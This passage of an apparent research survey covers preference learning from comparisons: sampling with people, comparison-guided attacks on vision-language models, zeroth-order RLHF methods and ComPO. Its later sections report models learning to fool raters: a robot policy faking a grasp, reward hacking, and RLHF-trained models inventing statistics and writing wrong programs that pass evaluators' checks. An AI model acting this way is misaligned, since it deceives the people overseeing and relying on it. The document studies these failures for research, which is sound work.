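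Suppose a participant believes that farmed fish are 4.7 cm tall with probability 0.6, 4.4 cm with probability 0.3 and 4.1 cm with probability 0.1. The chain starts at 4.1 cm, and the computer always proposes one of the other two heights at random. If it proposes 4.4 cm, the participant accepts with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%. From there, the participant accepts a proposal of 4.7 cm with probability 0.6/0.9, or 67%. From 4.7 cm, the participant accepts a proposal of 4.1 cm with probability 0.1/0.7, or 14%. The table shows where the chain is likely to be after a given number of choices.

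| Choices made | At 4.7 cm | At 4.4 cm | At 4.1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 43% | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 54% | 35% | 12% |
| 3 | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

After five choices, the percentages match the participant's beliefs, although nobody asked the participant for a probability. With γ = 2, the percentages would settle at 78%, 20% and 2%.

As in the Boundary Attack, each answer decides whether the search keeps a random step. But the chain compares the new stimulus with the current one, so it doesn't have to stay near a boundary, and later choices tend to bring it back after a mistaken answer. Careless answers still distort the result. If one stimulus is 99 times as likely as another, a chain moving between the two should spend 1% of its time at the less likely one. If the participant clicks at random on one trial in five, that share rises to about 11%,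 and collecting more answers won't lower it.

Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method by teaching people a category whose distribution the researchers had chosen. Participants learned to tell farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, which could be any height. They then made about 240 choices each, split across three chains that started at different heights. The chains recovered the average heights well, but the spread was larger than participants had learned, possibly because participants saw the heights imprecisely or because γ was below 1.

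The analysis covered 40 of the 50 people recruited. The researchers excluded eight because their three chains never crossed, which they took as a sign that the chains hadn't settled. The check is reasonable, but it means the good match comes from people for whom the method seemed to be working.

The researchers also ran chains for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, using stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions. They showed results for one participant, whose chains ended in a different region for each animal and produced recognizable average figures. Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo*, adapted the method to databases of separate items, such as words or pictures, that don't vary smoothly.

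### A slider instead of a choice

These chains are slow because each choice gives at most one bit and the computer proposes changes blindly. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems by giving participants a slider that changes one dimension of the stimulus, such as the hue of a color. The participant moves the slider until the color looks as much like lavender as possible, and the next step does the same with another dimension. Statisticians call this kind of one-variable-at-a-time procedure Gibbs sampling.

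Harrison and colleagues assumed that each slider position has a fixed value f plus some random noise, and that the participant picks the position with the highest total. For one standard type of noise, the probability of choosing position i is

exp(γf(i)) / Σ exp(γf(j))

where the sum runs over all positions. With only two positions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The derivation therefore also explains the binary choices without probability matching, because participants always pick what looks best to them at that moment.

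The team ran 25 experiments with 5,178 people, including those who only rated the results. The table lists the main searches.

| Stimuli | Dimensions | Chains × steps | Participants | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors, binary choice | 3 | 40 × 30 | 57 | 1,200 |
| Colors, slider | 3 | 40 × 30 | 53 | 1,200 |
| Colors, slider, 10 answers per step | 3 | 40 × 30 | 312 | 12,000 |
| Emotion in spoken sentences, slider | 7 | 220 × 21 | 110 | 4,620 |
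| Musical chords, slider | 2 | 50 × 40 | 134 | 2,000 |
| Faces, slider, 5 answers per step | 10 | 18 × 50 | 293 | 4,500 |

In the color experiments, participants searched for the colors of eight words, such as "lemon" and "eggshell", and 322 other people then rated how well the resulting colors matched the words. The slider chains got better ratings than the binary ones and improved faster. Slider answers took longer, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared the methods by total working time. Many of the binary chains were in the wrong part of the color space, with red samples for "grass" and blue ones for "lemon".

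The amount of information in each answer helps explain this. The experiment's color space contains about 3.7 million colors, so singling one out takes at least 22 binary choices, even if each gives a full bit, and a binary chain had only 30. A hue slider has 360 positions and can give up to 8.5 bits, so in principle three slider answers could specify any color. Real answers are much less precise, but the slider also lets participants see the alternatives before they answer, while progress in a binary chain depends on the computer proposing a good color.

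Tuning the size of the proposed changes in the binary method didn't fix the problem. When Harrison and colleagues made the changes smaller, chains often failed to reach the right color within 30 steps. Larger changes moved the chains around quickly but kept them from settling on a precise shade.

Pooling several people's answers helped the slider much more than the binary choice. Averaging ten slider answers gives a more precise position, while combining ten binary choices only decides whether to accept one random proposal. For the same total working time, single slider answers did better over the first few steps and pooled answers later. This makes sense because almost any reasonable answer is an improvement when the current color is far from the best one, and precision matters only close to it.

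Pooling also moves the search from sampling toward optimization. A chain that samples in proportion to exp(f) rarely gets near the highest approval when there are many dimensions. Suppose f has ten independent dimensions and falls by half the squared distance from its peak. The chain's samples will be about 5 below the peak on average, and under Bradley-Terry a person would prefer the peak to such a sample 99% of the time. If each step uses the mean of ten slider answers, the average shortfall drops to 0.5, and a person would prefer the peak only 62% of the time. With enough pooling, the sampler becomes a form of coordinate descent, the method that Jamieson and colleagues analyzed.

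The faces came from StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic photographs, and the ten sliders controlled its main directions of variation. Participants adjusted the sliders to make a face look "trustworthy", "intelligent" or "fun", among other adjectives. One pass through the sliders was enough to produce faces that other people rated highly for the chosen adjective. At five answers per step, one pass took 50 answers per chain.

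The generator makes such a low count possible. StyleGAN had already learned to produce faces, so participants only had to choose among them, whereas a search over individual pixels would have far more dimensions and mostly produce noise. The generator also limits what the search can find. Harrison and colleagues found that biases in the network's training photographs carried over to the results and may have contributed to the large number of white faces.

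### Choices without an answer key

These experiments show that human choices can steer a search through a space of up to ten dimensions, and that a few dozen slider answers may be enough when the dimensions are well chosen. The researchers looked for stimuli that people find typical, pleasant or fitting, not for stimuli that people misjudge, so the experiments don't show that such a search can find people's errors.

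A misjudgment is hard to define for most of the questions Harrison and colleagues asked. If people agree that a color looks like lavender, there is no further fact about lavender for them to be wrong about. The researchers wanted to reward careful work but had no correct answers to check against. In most experiments, they therefore repeated a few trials at the end and paid up to a dollar for consistency, a bonus that someone with a strong and stable bias would have earned in full.

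The face experiment comes closer to a question with a factual answer. Participants who produce a face that looks intelligent to most people have done what they were asked, but the face is poor evidence of how intelligent anyone is. Harrison and colleagues warn against confusing perceived intelligence with actual intelligence, and give the example of participants who associate glasses with intelligence. They advise against using the results to train machine-learning algorithms unless the researcher makes clear that the subject is human stereotypes. If a developer treated the same answers as judgments of actual intelligence, the effect of glasses would belong to b in f = q + b, and a policy that learned to add glasses would be exploiting its raters.

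Karduni, Markant and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement*, asked about facts. Participants chose which of two lines better represented the relationship between, for example, a diamond's weight and its price, or vaccination rates and illness. Each participant completed five chains of 100 choices. The researchers compared where the chains ended with what participants drew when asked directly, not with real data, so the experiment measured beliefs without testing whether they were true.

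Even as a measure of beliefs, the chain averages correlated only modestly with the drawings, at 0.12 to 0.45 across 92 participants, depending on the topic. Either method could be responsible for the weak agreement, but a hundred binary choices about a single number evidently don't guarantee a precise answer. The researchers had excluded 60 of the 152 people they recruited, some for suspicious patterns in their choices.

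A direct test would hold quality constant and let everything else vary. For example, participants could compare incorrect solutions to the same math problem, equally wrong but different in tone, length and layout, and choose the one that seemed more likely to be correct. With q fixed, their choices could only steer the search towards b. If people then accepted the final version as correct more often than the first, the search would have made the solution more misleading.

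### Putting a model in the participant's place

Researchers have also run these searches on AI models, which can answer far more questions than people. In an early example, *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 the color task with colors written as numbers. The binary chain took longest to settle, as it had with people, but its colors matched the human ones best for four of six objects. Even those four matched poorly, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, though spreading 500 samples over 1,800 color cells probably inflated the distances.

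More recent work uses vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) studied four: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B. They considered a slider, which had worked well with people, but the models swung it back and forth or barely moved it, and every new position meant generating another image. So they went back to binary choices and changed one of ten dimensions at a time.

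Each model completed ten chains of 2,000 choices for each of 23 concepts. At 10 seconds per choice, a person would need about 56 hours for one concept. Some chains still hadn't settled after 2,000 choices. For concepts such as "beautiful" and "cheap" in art, Gemini's and Qwen's chains from different starting points still disagreed strongly on at least half of the dimensions, while Claude's and GPT-5.4's mostly agreed.

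The choices led to faces with glasses for "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and to smiling faces for "fun" and "trustworthy". For "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking", all four models' choices moved a slider away from the end that the labeling software had named "East Asian". Cherep and colleagues present these results as candidate biases that need further study, because they could depend on the image generator or the slider labels, and may not carry over to real decisions. Still, a search steered only by a model's choices can evidently find preferences that developers would not want, for example in a model that screens job applicants.

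They also tested whether the comparison format itself was responsible. The models rated single images from 1 to 10 and, separately, chose between paired images from a fixed set in which only one slider varied. Both methods gave flatter, less informative results than the chains. Since the second method also used comparisons, the format alone can't explain the difference. In the chains, unlike the fixed sets, each question depended on earlier answers and the sliders could change in combination. Cherep and colleagues point out, however, that a sharper result isn't necessarily more accurate.

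### Finding a model's errors from its own comparisons

These models' choices of "intelligent" faces couldn't be checked against correct answers either. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, used a task that had correct answers. They took 57 photographs that every model in the study had recognized correctly, and searched for small changes that would make a model stop recognizing the object. A changed answer is therefore a mistake, as in the attacks on image classifiers. The design resembles the test with incorrect math solutions, but with a model as the rater.

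The attacker could see only the model's written answers, so Zhang and colleagues considered two ways to get a search signal from them. One was to ask the model how confident it was, as a number out of 100. They tested this on Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model whose internal scores are visible. As a search changed a picture step by step, the stated confidence took only a few values, mostly 0, 5 or 95, which made it almost as uninformative as a hard label.

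The other way was to show the model two versions of the picture and ask it to compare them. The search changed a random square of the picture and kept the change if the comparison favored it. On average, the model's answers followed the internal scores well. It sometimes accepted a change that made no progress, but only when the two versions were nearly tied. More often it rejected a change that would have helped, which wasted a query but didn't send the search in the wrong direction.

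Comparisons therefore gave a useful signal where ratings failed. This fits the hearing aid example. It doesn't conflict with Cherep and colleagues' finding that comparisons from a fixed set worked poorly, because this search also chose each pair based on earlier answers.

The search could make up to 1,000 queries per picture and change each color value by up to about 12.5% of its range. It succeeded on 3 of 57 pictures (5.3%) against the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, 12 (21.0%) against the 7-billion version and 27 (47.4%) against the 72-billion version. Liu and colleagues' attack on an ordinary image classifier did much better with the same number of queries and smaller changes. But it used a more refined search on a different kind of model, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder vision-language models are to fool.

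The smallest Qwen model always picked the first of the two pictures, even when the researchers swapped them, so its comparisons contained no information about the pictures. Its 5.3% success rate is better read as the result of a search without a signal than as evidence of a robust model. The difference between the other two models is too large to be chance, but the success rates alone can't show whether the 72B model compares pictures more reliably or has more errors close to the original pictures.

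Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way, but the image results outside the Qwen family give little support for that. The search succeeded on 26.3% of the 57 pictures for the 11B version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and 28.1% for the 90B version, a difference of one picture. Among the closed models, it succeeded on 45.6% for Claude Haiku 3.5, 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 26.3% for Claude Opus 4, 50.8% for GPT-4o mini and 35.1% for the newer GPT-5 mini. These rates show no steady rise with capability, though some of the differences may be chance, because with only 57 pictures a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

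It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an evaluator's comparisons can guide a search only if the evaluator can tell two similar inputs apart. This would apply to people too, so attentive raters who share a bias could be easier to exploit than careless ones.

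## Training a policy directly from comparisons

The searches described so far changed one picture, color or face at a time, whereas preference training changes the policy itself, which then produces new outputs for every prompt. The first large experiments of this kind used a few hundred to a few thousand human answers per task to train simulated robots to move and programs to play video games.

### Nine hundred answers for a backflip

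In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies without giving them a score. A person watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one or answered "tie" or "can't tell".

Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the simulator and used ordinary reinforcement learning to raise its score from a reward model. The software chose pairs of clips from this behavior and sent them to the person. The reward model learned to predict the person's choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula on the total reward in each clip. Christiano and colleagues added to the formula a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people make some mistakes even on obvious pairs.

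The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which learned to flip, land upright and repeat. Members of the research team trained it with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the project, gives the same count and adds that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the evaluator saw at most 45 minutes of that experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

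On standard robot tasks, training on 700 human answers nearly matched training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Compared with the program's answers, human error at most doubled the number of comparisons needed, and on some tasks it added none. The doubling is close to the 2.2-fold increase implied by the agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' raters, although each human result comes from a single run. On one task, human answers did better than the program's because the instructions told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

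### A robot that only seemed to grasp

The blog post also describes a policy that was supposed to make a robot grasp an object but learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be holding it. This is exploitation as defined earlier. In f = q + b, quality q is whether the robot holds the object, and b includes how the scene looks from one camera.

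The case isn't in the 2017 paper, and OpenAI doesn't report how many comparisons it used or how often the evaluators were wrong. The case is evidence that comparisons can teach a policy to exploit a rater's error, but we don't know how many answers that takes. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. More comparisons of the original view would only have kept rewarding the trick.

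In the same project, when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe such behavior as reward hacking. But in the Pong test, the program with access to the true score made the comparisons, so there was no human rater to fool. The reward model was wrong about situations that none of its comparisons covered. Fresh comparisons could correct that error, whereas they would have made the robot hand's problem worse.

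### Estimating the slope without a reward model

A reward model can introduce errors of its own, so some researchers have tried to do without one. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, apply the idea behind HopSkipJump's probes to a policy's parameters. Each update has five steps:

1. Pick a random direction v of length one in the space of the policy's d parameters, and make a second policy by moving a small distance μ along it.
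2. Produce N pairs of outputs, with one output in each pair from each policy.
3. Show every pair to M raters and record the share p who prefer the second policy's output.
4. Convert each share into an approval gap by running the choice formula backwards. For Bradley-Terry, the gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The average over the N pairs estimates how much more raters approve of the second policy.
5. Multiply this average by d/μ, and move the current policy along v in proportion to the result, or backwards if it is negative.

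Suppose N is 4 and the shares are 73%, 60%, 50% and 45%. The gaps are 0.99, 0.41, 0 and −0.20, and their average is 0.30, so the policy moves towards the perturbed version. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures only 1/d of the gradient on average.

The raters have to judge each pair many times because a new policy can win most comparisons while lowering average approval. If a change improves nine outputs out of ten by 0.5 but makes the tenth worse by 6, average approval falls by 0.15, yet the new policy wins 56% of single comparisons. Repeated answers show that the one loss is much larger than any of the nine gains. Chayti and colleagues' method of repeating a question until the answer changes could give the same information with fewer answers per pair, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model.

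Zhang and Ying make three main assumptions:

- The probability of a choice depends only on the gap in a hidden reward, through a known formula that rises with the gap.
- The inverse of that formula is not too steep.
- Average reward changes smoothly with the policy's parameters.

If training makes T updates, the average squared slope of the reward, at an update picked at random, is at most of the order

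Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^1.5/√N

Here H is the number of actions in an episode and also the highest possible reward. The first term falls as the policy makes more updates, the second as more raters judge each pair, and the third as each update uses more pairs. To bring all three down to ε, T has to grow as Hd/ε, M roughly as d⁴/ε², and N as H²d³/ε². The total number of human answers is the product of the three, or

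d⁸H³/ε⁵ × log(d/ε)

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the number of answers needed by at least 256. With constants set to one, a policy with ten parameters, H = 1 and ε = 0.1 would need 46 trillion answers. The rate also treats the steepness in the second assumption as a constant, but for Bradley-Terry it grows as e^H, which is about 485 million when H is 20.

In practice the method needs far fewer answers than that, but still many. Zhang and Ying tested it on a 5 × 5 grid, where a policy with 100 parameters collected rewards over 20 moves. Each move went the wrong way 40% of the time. Simulated raters gave 1,000 answers on each of 1,000 pairs, or a million answers per update. The final policy earned 1.94 on average, versus 1.80 for a policy trained through a reward model. Evaluation alone adds an uncertainty of 0.09 to each figure, so the advantage is small. In a similar test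 with another choice formula, cutting the panel from 1,000 raters to 100 lowered the return only from 2.13 to 2.02.

A single human rater would need about eight working years to answer the queries for each update. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may limit the method's practical use.

### ComPO: many queries from one stored answer

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from HopSkipJump's) also perturbs a policy's parameters at random, but it reuses comparisons already in a dataset instead of collecting new ratings of the result.

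Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular way to train on stored comparisons without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Only the difference between the two matters, so both probabilities can fall as long as that of the rejected response falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than either. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The problem seems to be worst for pairs of similar responses.

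For these pairs, ComPO replaces the DPO formula with a yes-or-no test. Let θ be the current parameters, z_i a random direction and r a small distance. The method computes

y_i = C(θ, θ + r z_i)

where C is −1 if the change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and +1 otherwise. It then looks for a sparse direction that best agrees with the answers, as in Cai and colleagues' SCOBO, and takes a step the opposite way, because −1 marks an improvement.

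C meets the mathematical definition of a comparison oracle, but it is software that looks up which response the stored label favors and calculates how the policy's probabilities have changed. In a typical run, ComPO used 100 stored pairs with 1,600 perturbations each, so the oracle answered 160,000 queries from 100 labels. Adding perturbations gives more information about the policy without showing anything more about what a rater would say. The labels in these experiments came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, rather than from people.

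Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, extended the method and restated its guarantee. They suppose that a smooth hidden function f agrees with the oracle about every pair of parameter settings, and that its gradient is approximately sparse. With high probability, at least one of the policies visited during training then has a slope below ε. The number of oracle calls grows as

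(1/ε²) × s log(2d/s)

As in SCOBO's bound, s measures how many parameters matter, and the total number of parameters, d, has little effect. The guarantee doesn't identify which visited policy is the good one, and nobody can find out by measuring the function's slope, because the function is hidden.

The first assumption is also much stronger than it looks, because no suitable f exists for ordinary pairs of responses. If a change makes both responses more likely, the oracle's answer is +1, "not better". If the change is then undone, both become less likely and the answer is again +1. An f that agrees with both answers must have the same value before and after the change. Unless the two probabilities always move in opposite directions, such changes cover a whole range of directions, and a smooth function that is level across a whole range of directions has zero gradient.

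The experiments fit this objection. With a smooth f, about half of all small random perturbations should be improvements. In one test, the average number of improvements for the first ten pairs ranged from 242 to 591, which is 15% to 37% if the test used the team's usual 1,600 perturbations.

ComPO may still work, but the evidence for it has to come from experimental results. The practical version changes only the model's output layer, replaces the sparse estimate with a plain average, and keeps only the largest entries. In a model with 7 billion parameters, each update changed about 1.5 million of them, or 0.02%. The table compares ordinary DPO with a version that used DPO on pairs whose responses clearly differed and ComPO on 100 of the other pairs. On both benchmarks, GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the model's response was better than a baseline response. The baseline came from GPT-4 Turbo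 on AlpacaEval 2 and from another GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with ComPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 26.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 35.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |

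The gains are probably smaller than they look. The 26.2% for Mistral-7B Instruct matches the best of five runs that Chen and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, and the mean of those runs was 25.0%, less than one point above DPO. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored almost four points below the DPO model. The average length of its responses had fallen from 513 to 468, and Arena-Hard's uncorrected win rate can favor longer responses. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the lower score but don't claim to have shown it.

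The 2026 extension also has the policy write new, unlabeled responses during training. It uses these to estimate how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and takes smaller steps when the drift is too large. Together with revisiting pairs that had produced usable updates, this raised the score of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 40.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 57.7% to 63.7% on Arena-Hard. DPO alone had reached 38.3% and 56.9%.

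### Why the parameter count is the wrong dimension

With a language model's parameter count as d, the √(d/T) bound seems to require far more comparisons than successful training runs have used.

| Training or data collection | Human answers |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, standard robot tasks | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, running on one leg | 800 |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 900 |
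| Christiano and colleagues, driving level with other cars | about 1,300 |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 per game |
| Whitfill and Slocum (2025), stated amounts for the better response | more than 25,000 |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022), comparisons within rankings | 200,000 to 1.2 million |

The bounds apply to a search that uses no information about how its d variables affect the answer. Zhang and Ying's method is such a search because it treats both the rater and the policy as black boxes, so the number of human answers it needs depends on the number of parameters. Ordinary preference training treats only the rater as a black box.

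Consider a policy with a billion parameters that answers a certain prompt with A, with probability p, or with B. Its average approval is p f(A) + (1 − p) f(B), and the gradient of this is

(f(A) − f(B)) ∇p

The vector ∇p has a billion entries, but the trainer can calculate all of them from the network by backpropagation. Only the coefficient of ∇p is unknown, and the trainer needs only its sign to know which way is uphill. One correct comparison of A with B gives that sign, and therefore the exact uphill direction in a billion dimensions. If the trainer instead perturbed the parameters at random and averaged the raters' yes-or-no answers, it would take about 520 million noiseless answers to reach a cosine of 0.5 with that direction.

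The same separation works for any number of possible outputs. The gradient of average approval is the average of

f(y) ∇ log π(y|x)

over the outputs y that the policy π writes for a prompt x. The second factor is known exactly. Raters have to supply information only about f, and only for outputs that the policy might write.

That could still be far too many outputs to judge one by one, so the trainer also relies on the reward model to generalize. Seventy hours of experience contain about 168,000 clips of 1.5 seconds. The people who taught the backflip saw at most 1,800 of them, and the reward model scored the rest. For the robot tasks, the reward model was a network with two layers of 64 units and more than 4,000 weights, yet 700 answers were enough to train it. So even the reward model's parameter count is a poor guide to the number of answers needed.

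The relevant quantity is the effective dimension, which we can roughly guess for the backflip. OpenAI's hand-written reward function combined four quantities: how fast the robot rolled backwards, its height, its backward slide, and how hard its joints were working. If four numbers can describe a passable backflip, it is less surprising that the robot could learn a good one from 900 answers.

Raters also can't prefer a useful behavior until it appears in the outputs. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so ordinary reinforcement learning found little to reward. Raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy they trained did better than one trained on the game's own score. Language models start with an advantage, because pretraining on human text has already made polite, organized or confident answers common. If one answer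 in eight has the desired tone, a trainer can expect to find one among eight samples, and seven comparisons are enough to pick the best. A network with random weights would produce only noise, so no number of comparisons between its outputs would teach it to write a polite letter.

Estimates of how much pretraining reduces the number of human answers needed still rest mostly on reasoning. ComPO's results suggest that 100 stored pairs may be enough to usefully adjust a model that already works well, but they are too uncertain to put a figure on the reduction.

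This also applies to exploitation. If one answer in eight makes a confident but unsupported claim, raters will see such claims often, the reward model can learn that raters like them, and backpropagation will find the parameters that produce more of them. A policy with billions of parameters is no harder to push towards this flaw than a small one. Training is less likely to reinforce a flaw that the policy almost never produces, because raters have few chances to reward it.

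### What training converges to

In these theorems, convergence means that small changes to the policy no longer raise the objective by much. For Zhang and Ying, the objective is the average of the hidden reward behind the raters' choices, which is the approval function f = q + b. Changes that fool raters count too, so training hasn't converged if a small change of this kind would still noticeably raise average approval.

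The result is local, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will find every such trick. A very effective deception could remain undiscovered if every path to it passes through outputs that raters dislike. Progress also slows near the end. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the steps increasingly canceled out as the slope approached zero.

ComPO's objective is a hidden function that agrees with the stored labels. If most of the labels favor longer responses, a policy that makes long responses more likely counts as better, whether or not the length helps the reader. The people or models that gave the labels can't revise them later, so any labeling mistake stays in the objective for all of the thousands of perturbations.

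The 2026 extension includes one theorem that refers to a "ground-truth reward". It says that the policy falls short of the best policy within a set distance of the starting model by at most

C × √err

The error err is the average squared difference, over pairs of responses from the starting model, between the true reward gap and the gap implied by the policy's probabilities. C is the largest factor by which any policy within that distance can raise the probability of a response.

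The theorem holds whether we take the true reward to be approval or quality, but err depends on which we choose. Suppose training fits approval perfectly, and the gaps in b between responses have a typical size of 0.5. Then err is zero when measured against approval, and the policy is the best available by that measure, but err is 0.25 when measured against quality, so the theorem allows a shortfall in quality of up to 0.5 × C, however many comparisons we train on.

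C can be very large even when the policy stays close to its starting point. Suppose the starting model writes a certain misleading response once in a million tries, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model rises by only about 0.006, but C has to be at least 1,000. A limit on the divergence therefore doesn't limit C, so Chen and colleagues have to assume a separate limit on C. The usual penalty on this divergence would do little to stop a rare misleading response from becoming a thousand times more common if raters, or the reward model that stands in for them, approved of it.

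## Rater error after preference training: two experiments

Measuring whether people make more mistakes when they judge a model that has been through preference training requires tasks with an answer key, because this can't be learned from convergence theorems. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks and 45 human evaluators. Their models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, so the results may not carry over to much stronger models.

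### Checking answers against the clock

The question-answering task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, each had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

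The answer key for QuALITY came from several readers who had no time limit. In APPS, a program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. They earned more for correct verdicts and never saw the same question twice.

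Wen and colleagues trained with three rewards, and learned only one of them from comparisons. They used 38,716 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read two models' responses and pick the better one. A second reward for question answering imitated people's verdicts on single answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

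The table gives false positives as the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Reward used in training | Approval | Correctness | Evaluator error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena comparisons (questions) | +9.4 points | about 52% → 50% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Verdicts on single answers (questions) | +6.0 points | barely changed | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
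| Two simplest tests (programs) | +14.3 points | barely changed | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% evaluators would get by flipping a coin. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 24.1 points for question answering, which is the result for the model trained on single verdicts. The increase was almost the same, 23.5 points, for the model trained on comparisons.

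For the model trained on Arena comparisons, a rise in wrong but approved outputs accounts for practically all of the gain in approval. The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved plus the share that are correct but rejected, and approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. The first share therefore rose by half of 7.4 + 9.4 + 2, or about 9 points. If correctness didn't change in programming, the same calculation gives a rise of about 14 points, which is again the whole gain in approval.

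Each false-positive rate rests on roughly 100 questions, so its standard error is about 5 points. Both question-answering experiments started from the same model, yet its initial false-positive rate was 46.7% on one set of questions and 41.0% on the other. An increase of 23.5 points is too large to be this kind of noise. Error rates also rose for 76% of the evaluators who judged the Arena-trained model and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones.

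After training, the question-answering model still made up evidence, but more convincingly. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests.

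The Arena reward used none of the 35 evaluators' answers. If training taught the model to mislead them, it did so without querying them, using comparisons that other people had made on other prompts. Attacks through a substitute network rely on the same kind of transfer. The number of comparisons was also moderate, about a fifth of the lowest estimate for the dataset of Ouyang and colleagues.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself and had people evaluate them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than with the flawed rewards. On question answering, the arguments were often so unconvincing that evaluators chose "unsure". This makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning makes errors more convincing regardless of the reward. It doesn't show that comparisons are the cause, because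 the two rewards that involved no comparisons had similar effects.

### What the question-answering model could read

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these experiments and found that it cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of a typical passage, before giving it to the policy. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o classified the shortened text as insufficient to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could score whether an argument sounded right but couldn't check it against the passage.

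When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the Arena reward, the reward rose during training and correctness fell slightly, as in the original paper. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a model is right about half the time regardless of its arguments, so only the arguments could improve.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Correctness now rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passages but kept the new model and prompts, correctness stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the text therefore explains most of the improvement, while the newer model or the new prompts may explain why the decline disappeared.

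This fits the earlier point about slopes. Here, q in f = q + b is whether the answer is correct, and b includes how persuasive the argument is. A policy that can't read the passage can barely raise q, so training can raise approval almost entirely through b. Once the policy can read the passage, giving correct answers becomes the easier way to earn reward, provided the reward model can identify them.

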